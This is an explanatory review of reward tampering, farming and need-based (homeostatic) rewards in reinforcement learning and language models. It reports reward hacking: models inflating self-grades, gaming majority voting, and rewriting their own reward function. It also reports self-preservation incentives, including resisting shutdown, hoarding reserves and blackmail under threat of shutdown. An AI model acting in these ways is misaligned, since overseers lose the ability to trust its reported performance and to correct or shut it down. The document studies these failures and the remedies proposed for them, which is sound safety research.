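*Farming* means repeating a rewarded event in the world for the reward alone. For example, an agent rewarded for picking up a key might keep dropping it and picking it up again. *Reward tampering*, or wireheading, means acting on the reward process instead of on what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides tampering into two kinds. An agent tampers with the reward function when it changes the rule that computes the reward,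 as the robot would if it moved its set point from 80 percent to 50. It tampers with the input when it falsifies the information that the rule uses, as the robot would if it rewired its gauge to read 80.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both in a gridworld where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, stepping on certain tiles switches whether rocks and diamonds add to or subtract from the agent's reward. An agent that only maximises its reward makes rocks and diamonds both add to it, then pushes everything into the goal area. In the other version, the agent can make its own camera show diamonds that aren't there.

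Input tampering is harder to recognise when the reward depends on needs, because the agent is supposed to change its internal state. For example, a robot can raise its battery reading by charging or by rewiring the gauge, but only charging fills the battery. Some needs, like the hunger of the companion robot Mini, exist only in software. Overwriting such a need satisfies it completely, and only the behaviour the designer wanted it to produce is lost.

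### Why a capped reward looked safe

By the return formula, an agent can never earn more from relieving its needs than its starting drive, even by tampering. With gamma at 0.99, an agent that could give itself a reward of 1 at every step would get a return of 100. By contrast, an agent that starts with a drive of 0.75 and can reset its needs at will gets at most 0.75, because there is little left to relieve after the first reset. If doing the task earns more than that, an agent that maximises its return has no reason to give up the task.

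*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether this cap protects the task when an ordinary learner is in control. The tests used two small gridworlds. In DoorKey, agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, they had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. Solving the task earned a reward between 0.1 and 1, with more for faster solutions. The agents could see only a seven-by-seven window of squares.

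Each agent had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. All three started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount per step, up to 1. A new view reduced the first need by 0.1, while picking up the key or opening the door set the matching need to zero. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. The agent's reward was the task reward plus the fall in drive.

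One of the seven actions normally does nothing, but in some runs Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. Pressing this "button" on the first step earns 0.75, the most the needs can yield.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, the algorithm also used for Yoshida's four-legged agents. PPO updates its policy using *advantages*, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent had predicted. Many programs normalise the advantages by rescaling each batch to the same spread. Metoyer trained agents with and without normalisation, for two million steps per run, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90 percent of episodes at the end of training.

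| World | Need growth per step | Normalised advantages | Solved without button | Solved with button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it.

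### The failure was in the learning

The agents gave up the task even though completing it would have given them a higher return than pressing the button alone. An agent that fails gets no task reward, so its return is at most 0.75. Metoyer generated 200 layouts of each world, found the shortest solution for each, and calculated the return for an agent that followed it, pressing the button at the start and, if it helped, once more just before the goal. The lowest return on any layout was 1.46.

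The shortest solution in a typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps. An agent that presses once and then follows that solution earns 0.75 for the press and, after discounting, about 0.82 for reaching the goal. It loses at most a few hundredths as its needs grow back.

Every optimal policy on these layouts therefore solves the task, but also tampers a little. With need growth at 1/160, the best of the paths that Metoyer compared included one button press on 143 DoorKey layouts and two on the other 57. An exact calculation on a smaller grid, which left out the agent's need for new views, gave a similar result. There, the button added only 0.012 to the best return at a growth of 1/160 and 0.048 at 1/40, because the key and the door relieve the needs anyway.

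Metoyer checked the 200 layouts only after the experiments, and the check assumes an agent that can see the whole grid. But a limited view cannot explain the collapse, because agents with the same view solved most runs when they had no button.

The agents' policies stayed close to random, so it would be too strong to say that they learned to tamper. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and its maximum with seven actions is 1.95. In the four DoorKey settings with a button, median entropy at the end of training was 1.84 to 1.94, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 without a button. The agents picked up the key in 73 to 92 percent of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent.

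A random agent presses the button on 14 percent of steps. With need growth at 1/160, the trained agents pressed it on 6 percent of steps with normalisation and 10 percent without. At 1/40, they pressed it on 27 percent with normalisation and 19 percent without. Every run exceeded Metoyer's threshold for repeated tampering, which is more than five presses per episode, but a random agent would also exceed it, with about 91 presses in a full episode.

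Pressing at random would earn most of the relief that the trained agents got, which left them little to learn from their needs. If an agent presses at random and nothing else relieves its needs, its discounted relief works out to about 0.69 when needs grow by 1/160 per step. The trained agents got 0.69 to 0.71. When needs grow by 1/40 per step, random pressing yields about 0.54 and the trained agents got 0.70 to 0.72, so they probably did learn something about when to press in that case.

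Metoyer similarly suggests that near-random behaviour already collects most of the available relief, and that the frequent small rewards from the button obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. The training logs fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Half the agents with a button had reached the goal by chance within about 27,000 steps, but of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had ever partly learned to reach it. All the runs used the same entropy bonus, a small reward that PPO gives for varied behaviour, so a smaller bonus might have changed the result.

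### What a press has to cost

Metoyer then charged the agent for each press. These runs used DoorKey with normalised advantages and need growth at 1/160.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing | Median episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 |

On the smaller grid, the optimal policy stops pressing once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114, which is between the values in the two middle rows. Metoyer still expected the learner to keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and solve only about 3 of the 20 runs, but it solved all 20.

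The penalties that a random agent accumulates may explain the sharp change. With a penalty of 0.01 per press, a random agent that never finds the goal loses about 0.14 in discounted penalties and keeps most of its 0.69 in relief. With a penalty of 0.1, it loses about 1.43, twice what it gains, so it has a strong reason to stop acting at random. Agents with the 0.1 penalty learned more slowly than agents without a button, and 7 of the 20 still pressed it at least once per episode.

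### Were the needs any use?

In DoorKey with normalised advantages, agents with only the task reward solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20, and adding the button cut it to 1. A satisfaction signal that the agent could trigger by itself was therefore worse than no signal. Metoyer limits this claim to DoorKey with normalisation, because without normalisation agents with only the task reward solved no runs, so no signal could do worse. The KeyCorridor results are consistent with the claim, though. Agents there solved all 20 runs with only the task reward and none with needs and a button.

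The rise from 11 to 20 seems to have come from the one-off rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, rather than from any urgency created by growing needs. To test whether growing needs helped, Metoyer trained agents whose needs never grew back. They first solved DoorKey after a median of 283,000 steps, compared with 312,000 for agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step. The one-off rewards depend on the designer already knowing the route to the goal.

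Another test kept only the need for new views and compared it with a count-based novelty bonus that reset each episode. Agents with the novelty bonus solved the task in 17 of 20 runs. Agents with the need solved it in 11 runs when the need grew by 1/640 per step and in none when it grew by 1/160. When Metoyer moved the trained agents to a larger grid, those with the novelty bonus solved the task in 8 runs, and those with the need solved it in 6 runs at the slower growth rate and none at the faster one. The difference between 8 and 6 could easily be chance, but on average the agents with the novelty bonus succeeded more often on both grids than agents with the need at either growth rate.

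### Farming without a button

Agents without a button sometimes farmed the key for reward instead. In DoorKey with normalised advantages, this became more common as needs grew faster. No agent did it when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 4 of 20 did at 1/60, 9 of 20 at 1/40, and 18 of 20 at 1/30.

Farming was not worthwhile either. When needs grew by 1/20 per step, the farmers' average discounted return was −0.94, while the best solving path returned at least 0.97 on every layout. Dropping and regrabbing the key relieves one need while the other two climb towards their maximum. One repeat can still be worthwhile when needs grow this fast, and the best path Metoyer found included one repeat on 199 of 200 layouts.

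An agent can keep collecting reward by repeating pick-ups or door events if each one gives a fixed bonus and there is no penalty when needs come back, because nothing caps the total. All 20 agents trained with this bonus did so, averaging about 297 pick-ups and a return of 77 per episode.

Why agents farm a capped reward remains unclear. Metoyer devised a formula for how tempting farming should be in each setting, but it failed. It predicted that lowering gamma to 0.95 would cut the number of farmers from 7 in 10 to at most 2, but the number stayed at 7. Another idea was that agents start farming before they first find the goal. If so, starting some agents in the goal's room early in training should have reduced farming, but 10 of 20 still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 without this help. Switching off normalisation eliminated farming, which Metoyer had not predicted. Metoyer had also expected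 farming in KeyCorridor, but agents there picked up the key repeatedly early in training and then stopped.

Nine of the study's 23 hypotheses failed. Metoyer wrote down the predictions before each round of test runs, which makes the successful ones more convincing, although no outside service timestamped them. The collapse with the button was large and appeared in both worlds, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was tested with only one learning algorithm in two small gridworlds.

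Language models can also collect reward without doing the task, even when doing the task would earn more. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), models played Boat Race, a text gridworld in which arrow tiles reward a boat for moving round a track. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, ended up moving on and off one arrow tile. It averaged 9.4 points of visible reward, while a version of the open model Qwen3 that completed laps averaged 24.1.

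### When cheating really pays

In other experiments, agents can get more reward from the shortcut than from the task. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents to find a goal in a nine-room maze. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, but those also rewarded for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Like the faulty light described earlier, the television never became predictable, so agents could keep getting reward by changing the channel. They learned far more slowly, although some still learned to reach the goal in long runs.

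*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) reduces this to a small problem in which watching the television gives more total reward than doing the task. With a large enough weight on curiosity, the agent reliably learned to watch. Unlike Metoyer's agent, it was maximising its reward correctly.

The evidence from drug-like rewards is weaker. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) added a "drug" to the game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits itself or a wall. In one setting, the drug gave 120 points and lengthened the snake by eight units, while a seed gave 20 points and lengthened it by one. The drug therefore gives more points at once but fewer per unit of growth (15 rather than 20), and the snake eventually runs out of room.

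Agents in the two settings with a rewarding drug scored lower than agents whose drug was worthless. But they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, and the difference was not significant. The grid always held one drug and one seed, so a snake that ate whichever was nearer would eat them in similar proportions. This setting also fails to meet the condition that Behzadan and colleagues derived to guarantee addiction, although they state that it does. The condition requires (6 − 1)/0.9, about 5.6, to be greater than 60.

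Language models that grade themselves provide a clearer case. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself but an outside measure set the reward. In a third, it gave no grades.

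When Llama's reward for writing summaries came from its own grades, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the outside score stayed at about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 without self-grading. But an agent that cheats can still do its task. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still answered 75 percent of the problems correctly.

Africa and Ting prove that cheating is optimal whenever an agent can always give itself the maximum reward and honest work earns less on average. An agent that grades itself, for example, can collect the full reward every time by giving itself a 1. A drive-reduction reward doesn't meet this condition, because satisfying a drive a second time earns reward only for as much of the drive as has returned since the first.

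Majority voting has the same weakness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that worked out the right answers to a chemistry problem and a physics problem but then gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it received full reward.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why such collapses appear mainly when a model trains on many problems. A parameter that affects every answer, such as a preference for a certain number, gets training signal from all the problems, while one that affects a single problem gets only a small share. Adding problems therefore slows the learning of each separate answer and gives the shared preference more time to dominate.

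Some models tamper with the reward function itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function without having been trained to do so. This happened in less than 1 percent of trials, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. The review notes that such a series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

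### Which remedies have evidence

Removing the button or penalizing its use heavily enough worked in Metoyer's experiments. But a program has to detect tampering to penalize it, and a designer who can detect tampering can often block it. A penalty is more useful when the same action has a legitimate use, such as resetting a faulty gauge.

Rewarding self-grading models on an outside measure instead of their own grades removed most of the damage. The models remained somewhat overconfident, and their grades for summaries were still about 0.55 too high, compared with 0.92 when the grades set the reward. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might still inflate its grades to influence people's decisions about it.

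In experiments by He and colleagues, training with majority voting stayed stable on 128 problems or fewer and collapsed on 512 or more. Ding prevented the collapse in a small network by removing the shared preference. A bonus for varied answers across problems stopped the model from giving the same answer to every problem but did not preserve accuracy.

Curious agents need a reward that they cannot keep earning from noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) proposes rewarding learning progress for this reason. *BAMDP Shaping* converted the curiosity reward into a form that did not favour watching a noisy television, and its agent then found the task reward faster. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) gave an agent a memory of earlier surprises. This agent watched less television, but it still got more curiosity reward from the television than from anything else.

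Encouraging exploration has not worked well. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on their gridworlds, and the models settled on locally rewarding behaviour before discovering anything safer. Neither prompts to explore nor an entropy bonus fixed this. Switching off normalisation stopped some of Metoyer's agents from farming, but it did not help those with a button. Without normalisation, agents with only the task reward learned nothing.

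Everitt and colleagues instead try to remove the incentive to tamper. They argue for their designs mathematically but don't test them in experiments. In one design, the agent scores every plan with its current reward function. If the robot considers moving its set point to 50 percent, it scores the outcome against its current set point of 80 percent, so the change gains it nothing. One version of this agent also tries to stop its designer from changing its reward function. Another plans as if its reward function will never change, so it neither seeks nor resists changes.

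They suggest preventing input tampering by computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest readings. A robot that has rewired its gauge still has reason to believe its battery is empty, so the rewiring doesn't increase its reward. This would not work for Metoyer's agents, because their needs exist only in software and the button really does set them to zero. The designer would have to tie each need to something outside the program, such as whether the door is open.

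Removing the incentive to press the button would not necessarily have led Metoyer's agents to solve the task. They already had far more to gain from solving it than from pressing the button, and PPO still failed to find the solution.

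## Do needs that can be satisfied make an AI system safer?

A robot at its set point gains nothing from more charge. Some researchers hope that the same property would make powerful AI systems safer, because much of the worry about them concerns goals with no stopping point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a highly intelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up turning everything, including people, into paperclips.

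Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues for building systems with several needs instead. Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, makes four main claims:

- Too much of a good thing is bad even for the goal it serves. Overeating harms the body that food is supposed to sustain.
- An agent has to meet all its needs together. Eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink.
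- An agent with no unmet needs can stop. If its target is 100 paperclips, it makes about 100 and then rests.
- When each goal has a limit, less is at stake, so the agent has less reason to take extreme actions or resist correction.

Pihlakas suggests a reward that the agent receives at every step:

reward = −(weight₁ × gap₁² + weight₂ × gap₂² + …)

This reward is the negative of the drive, with each gap squared and weighted by importance. It differs from the drive-reduction reward, and the difference affects how much the agent gains from staying switched on or building up reserves.

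### What the formula limits

Under the formula, the reward has a maximum but no minimum. With a weight of 1, one point of charge raises the robot's reward by 1 when it is one point short of its target, but by 59 when it is 30 points short. The same change therefore matters much more far from the set point than near it, so anyone who can push a variable far out of range can put strong pressure on the agent.

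The formula also needs a sensible set point for every goal, and many jobs don't provide one as the body does. Pihlakas accepts that goals such as accumulating money have no natural limit, and recommends diminishing returns for them. If the reward is the logarithm of the amount, for example, going from 100 to 200 adds as much reward as going from 200 to 400. This encourages the agent to turn to other goals, but more money always adds some reward.

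The claim that an agent must meet its needs together is only partly true. Overeating can't offset thirst under this formula, because overeating also lowers the reward. But squaring the shortfalls makes small ones count for very little. Suppose an agent has to distribute a total harm of 10. If one person suffers all of it, the penalty is 100. If ten people suffer 1 each, the penalty is 10, and if a hundred people suffer 0.1 each, it is 1. Pihlakas warns that a large harm to a group can almost disappear from the penalty when the program splits it into small harms to individuals. The designer then has to add a measure for the group as a whole.

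*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes balancing several objectives as a basic competency for all animals and one of the hardest things for AI. It attributes the difficulty to the usual practice of expressing the goal as a single function. Pihlakas' formula is also a single function, though its shape favours balance more than a plain sum does.

### Needs that come back

An agent's needs grow again after they are satisfied, so the agent can rest only for a while. Pihlakas concedes this, noting that a human need for novelty can be satisfied today and return tomorrow. Because such a need keeps returning, it can be limited at any one time and still have no limit over a lifetime.

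A need that never ends may give an agent a reason to stay switched on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that a system rationally pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being disabled, even if nobody programmed it to, because it would make no further progress once disabled.

Whether needs that can be satisfied make an agent safer depends on whether its reward covers what happens after it is switched off. Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.9 can hold its drive at 1 for as long as it runs. If someone switches the robot off, the drive grows by 1 per step until it reaches 10.

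| Reward | Return if it keeps running | Return if someone switches it off |
|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction, counted until switch-off | 0 | 0 |
| Minus the drive, counted until switch-off | −10 | 0 |
| Drive reduction, counted after switch-off too | 0 | −6.1 |
| Minus the drive, counted after switch-off too | −10 | −71 |

If the count stops when the robot is switched off, the robot either has no preference or does better switched off. If the count continues, it does better by staying on. The last two rows apply to many useful systems, because a house has to stay warm and a patient's blood sugar has to stay in range whether or not the machine is running. These needs return every day, so an agent that plans for those outcomes repeatedly has a reason to keep running.

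The agent no longer has this reason if it expects something else to take over. If another system will hold the drive at 1, the robot gets the same return in both of those rows whether it is on or off. The problem remains if the agent judges that its replacement would do worse. Pihlakas also suggests slowing such systems down gradually instead of stopping them abruptly.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a more general objection to Omohundro's argument, from the philosopher Gallow. He finds that randomly selected desires only bias an agent towards certain choices, and that we should not think an agent more likely than not to choose to promote its own survival. But a designer who gives a robot a need for charge has not selected its desires at random, and that need directly rewards the robot for keeping its battery charged.

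### The price of certainty

Recurring needs also give an agent a reason to build up reserves, as the robot did when it charged past its set point before a long trip. It is unclear when an agent would stop accumulating them.

Suppose each charger in a building fails on one day in ten, independently of the others. The robot's drive is 100 on days when no charger works and 0 on all other days. The robot starts with one charger and can install more. The discount factor, gamma, is 0.99 per day.

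| Chargers | Chance that none works | Average drive | Gain from the last charger (drive reduction) | Gain from the last charger (minus the drive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | | |
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 9 | 900 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |

The gain shrinks with each added charger but never reaches zero. If installing chargers has no drawback for the robot, it always does better by installing another, even though its need has a limit. The gains are a hundred times larger in the last column because the reward used there lacks the factor (1 − gamma).

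Subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each charger changes the result. The robot then stops at three chargers if its reward is drive reduction, and at five if its reward is minus the drive. Raising gamma to 0.999 adds only one charger in the second case. So even a modest penalty prevents endless accumulation, provided that it applies to everything the agent uses.

Pihlakas expects the agent's other needs to discourage extra effort on any one need, because that effort leaves the others unmet. Pihlakas would also apply diminishing returns to safety measures, since an AI with too strict a safety goal might otherwise use all the resources it can get to check that it is safe. But an agent whose other needs are already satisfied loses little by making extra effort. It might also write a second program to do the work, and that program's effort might not count against the agent's other needs. The designer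 could penalize the agent for whatever its helpers use, but would first have to find out what they use.

Another remedy is to treat a 99 percent chance of success as enough, so the robot stops at two chargers. Replacing the set point with a comfortable range does not have the same effect, because the variable can still drift out of the range and the agent still gains by making that less likely.

A preference for certainty can also bring an agent into conflict with people. Suppose someone occasionally borrows a robot's charger, so that the robot's charge swings between two points above its target and two points below. The average charge is on target, but if the penalty is the square of the gap, the robot still incurs a penalty of 4 per step. It would reduce that penalty by keeping the person away from the charger.

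### Accepting correction

Pihlakas argues that an agent at its set points has little reason to stop people from changing them. But an agent that judges the future by its current set points, as in one of Everitt and colleagues' designs, has a reason to prevent the change even if its needs are easy to satisfy.

Pihlakas avoids this by requiring the agent to assume that its set points may change, and by giving it further needs, such as being agreeable and not harming its operators. The agent should neither resist nor cause changes to its set points. Much of the design's safety comes from these requirements, which a designer could also impose on an agent with unlimited goals. Pihlakas says that the details still need to be worked out and tested.

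*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) relies much less on bounding the reward. Its agent has five objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and earning a bounded task reward. They are strictly ranked, so no gain in a lower objective can make up for a loss in a higher one. Nayebi proves that this agent is corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown, in a single round of a game about an off switch. The paper also gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation over longer periods, provided that the agent has learned its objectives accurately and plans nearly optimally.

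A cap on the reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour from a learner either, as Metoyer found with the button that reset an agent's needs.

### Tests in gridworlds

Pihlakas (2024) turned several of these ideas into tests in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*. The agent lives on a grid with a usable area of five by five squares. Depending on the test, it has to collect food, avoid predators, keep its food and water levels within a range, gather gold and silver, let food regrow, or share a single food tile with another agent.

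Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms, including PPO and deep Q-networks, for about a million steps per trial and 100 trials per test. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, had one trial per test and learned only from the history in its prompt. For comparison, Pihlakas ran an agent that moved at random and one that followed handwritten rules. The table shows average scores on layouts that changed between episodes. The deep Q-network in the table is the version that scored highest when food or water had to stay in range.

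| Test | Random | Deep Q-network | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food, no limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Collect food, avoid predators | −3.81 | 19.00 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, plus gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
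| Let food regrow | 9.04 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Share food | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The deep Q-network and GPT-4o-mini could both collect food without a limit, but neither kept food in range meaningfully better than chance. Keeping the layout fixed raised the best score for keeping food in range only slightly, to −72.91, still far below the score of the handwritten rules.

Judging by their scores, these agents probably never ate or drank at all. GPT-4o-mini scored −92.75 with one need and exactly twice that with two. Two learners trained with another algorithm, A2C, got the same pair of scores on fixed layouts, and agents that ate different amounts would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places. When gold was available, GPT-4o-mini scored 16.45 points more, as it would if it collected gold and still went without food and water. Neglecting a need is dangerous in its own way,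 but it is not runaway consumption.

The tests also don't show that needs are too hard to learn, since Yoshida's four-legged agents learned to balance two nutrients. Those agents were rewarded for reducing their drive, whereas Pihlakas' scores penalise the agent at every step when a level is out of range, which may be harder to learn from. The test on regrowing food has a different problem. The random agent did best because it was slow to find the food, which gave the food time to spread.

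None of these tests covers correction. Pihlakas plans environments in which some agents change the goals of others, and in which an agent may get the chance to take a reward at another's expense.

### Language models with two needs

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) removed the grid. A language model reads its current levels and past rewards as text and replies with the amounts to consume. Each level has a target of 100 and drifts at random. Consuming a unit earns 1 point, but once a level is more than 10 away from its target, the model loses 10 points per step for every unit of the gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each played ten games of 100 steps.

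With one need, both models mostly kept the level near its target, and they waited when it was too high. With two independent needs, they often began well and then let one level rise far above its target. In one game, GPT-4o mini kept both levels in range for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second, which ended 227 units above its target. In another, it consumed more and more, reaching 325 units in a single step. By then, the second level was 10,984 units too high. Those 325 units earned 325 points, while the penalty for the excess was about 109,840.

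The models also struggled with two goals that had diminishing returns instead of targets. They could divide up to 10 units per step between the goals. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 into the first goal from step 11 onwards, and the totals ended at 1,076 and 154. By the end, 10 units added 0.9 points for the first goal but would have added 6.3 for the second, and the imbalance was reducing the score by another 460 points per step. A hint in the prompt that balance improves the score helped but didn't prevent every failure.

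Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually don't recover once they switch to this behaviour. One possible cause is that the models copy their own recent actions instead of responding to the current levels. Another is that their training rewarded plain sums of several goals, which can favour pursuing one and neglecting the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest training models on rewards with diminishing returns, but their experiments don't test this.

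These results show that describing a limited goal to a model is not enough to limit its behaviour. They are weaker evidence about need-based rewards, because neither model had trained on them. The published tables show selected failures and give no overall scores, and some games went well from start to finish. The February 2026 version of the paper still covers only these two models, both small and released in 2024. Much stronger models now carry out long tasks, and we can't tell from these experiments whether they would fail in the same way.

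### Whose needs should count?

The needs discussed so far could belong to the machine or to the people it serves. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that today's language models have no needs of their own. A living thing must keep producing and repairing itself or it dies, and evolution has given it a drive to do so. A language model produces text for others and takes its goals from their prompts, so in Heylighen's view it has no motive to preserve itself or compete for resources. If this is right, giving it bodily needs would create such a motive. It could also make the machine able to suffer, since Heylighen considers bodily vulnerability necessary for feeling and suffering.

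An AI system without a built-in drive may not be much safer, though. Pihlakas and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which the threat of shutdown led a model to blackmail a person. Heylighen accepts that language models absorb human values from their training text, and they might absorb human reactions to danger in the same way.

Other researchers want machines to be vulnerable. In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed "feeling machines" based on homeostasis. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man define a vulnerable body as one that becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. In one of their simulated worlds, an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and the episode ends if either agent's energy falls below −1. Energy falls by 0.001 units per step, so an immobile agent has about 300 steps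 in which the other agent can bring it food.

Yoshida and Man used such agents to ask what would make one help another. In the simplest world, only one agent, the Possessor, can act. At each step it either eats, which sets its own energy to high, or passes food, which sets its partner's energy to high. High energy becomes low with a probability of 10 percent per step. The episode ends when either agent has had low energy for ten steps in a row, or after 2,000 steps. There were four versions of the Possessor:

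| Possessor | Sees its partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in its own | Learned to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | No |
| Affective | No | Yes, with a weight of 0.5 | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes, with a weight of 0.5 | Yes, and more selectively |

Seeing the need was not enough because, without coupling, the Possessor gains nothing by passing food. The drive is about 3.00 when energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. If the Possessor has high energy and passes food instead of eating, it runs a 10 percent risk of low energy, which raises its expected drive by 0.29. With a coupling weight of 0.5, feeding a hungry partner lowers its drive by 1.47, which more than offsets that increase. Any weight above 0.1 would be enough to produce an immediate net gain.

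The same four versions showed the same pattern in two worlds where agents had to move and carry food. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) reports how long both agents survived on a small grid. Pairs whose Possessor only observed its partner lasted about 300 to 370 steps, roughly how long the partner would live without food, since it starts near its set point, uses 0.003 units per step and dies at −1. Pairs with coupling but no observation lasted 2,147 steps on average.

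A machine with needs of its own can still favor them over people's needs. Suppose a robot and a person's medical device share one charger, and the robot is rewarded for reducing the square of each one's need, with a weight of 1 for its own and 0.5 for the device's. The robot then gains more from giving itself a small amount of charge unless the device's need is at least twice its own. A designer could raise the device's weight, or give the robot no needs except those of the people it serves, but both options require information about what people need.

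### Reading someone else's need

Coupling without observation produced crude help. The Possessor couldn't tell when its partner was hungry, so it passed food at all sorts of energy levels. This kept the partner alive, but a person might not want to be fed when they aren't hungry. Pihlakas and colleagues similarly worry that an AI could overfeed people or make them excessively happy because it gains from doing so.

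Yoshida and Man's 2025 experiments also removed direct access to the partner's energy. Each agent instead displayed an "expression", five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from its energy. The Possessor knew its own energy and could see its own expression, so it learned to infer energy from expression and applied this to its partner. With this training, pairs in the full condition survived for an average of 2,625 steps when the Possessor's policy received the raw expression and 2,812 when it received the decoded energy. Without it, they survived for 1,125 and 1,182 steps. Learning to read the partner's need therefore more than doubled survival, although even untrained pairs did better than those without coupling.

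This method works because both agents turn energy into expression in exactly the same way. Machines and people don't express their states in the same way, so a machine could not learn to read people from its own states alone. People also have many needs that don't show on their faces.

An agent that relies on expressions may also try to change the expression instead of the need. Heylighen recounts AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a system that measures happiness by counting smiles and fills the universe with tiny smiley faces. In Yoshida and Man's worlds, the Possessor could change its partner's expression only by feeding it, so the experiments don't show whether a coupled agent would fake the signal if it could.
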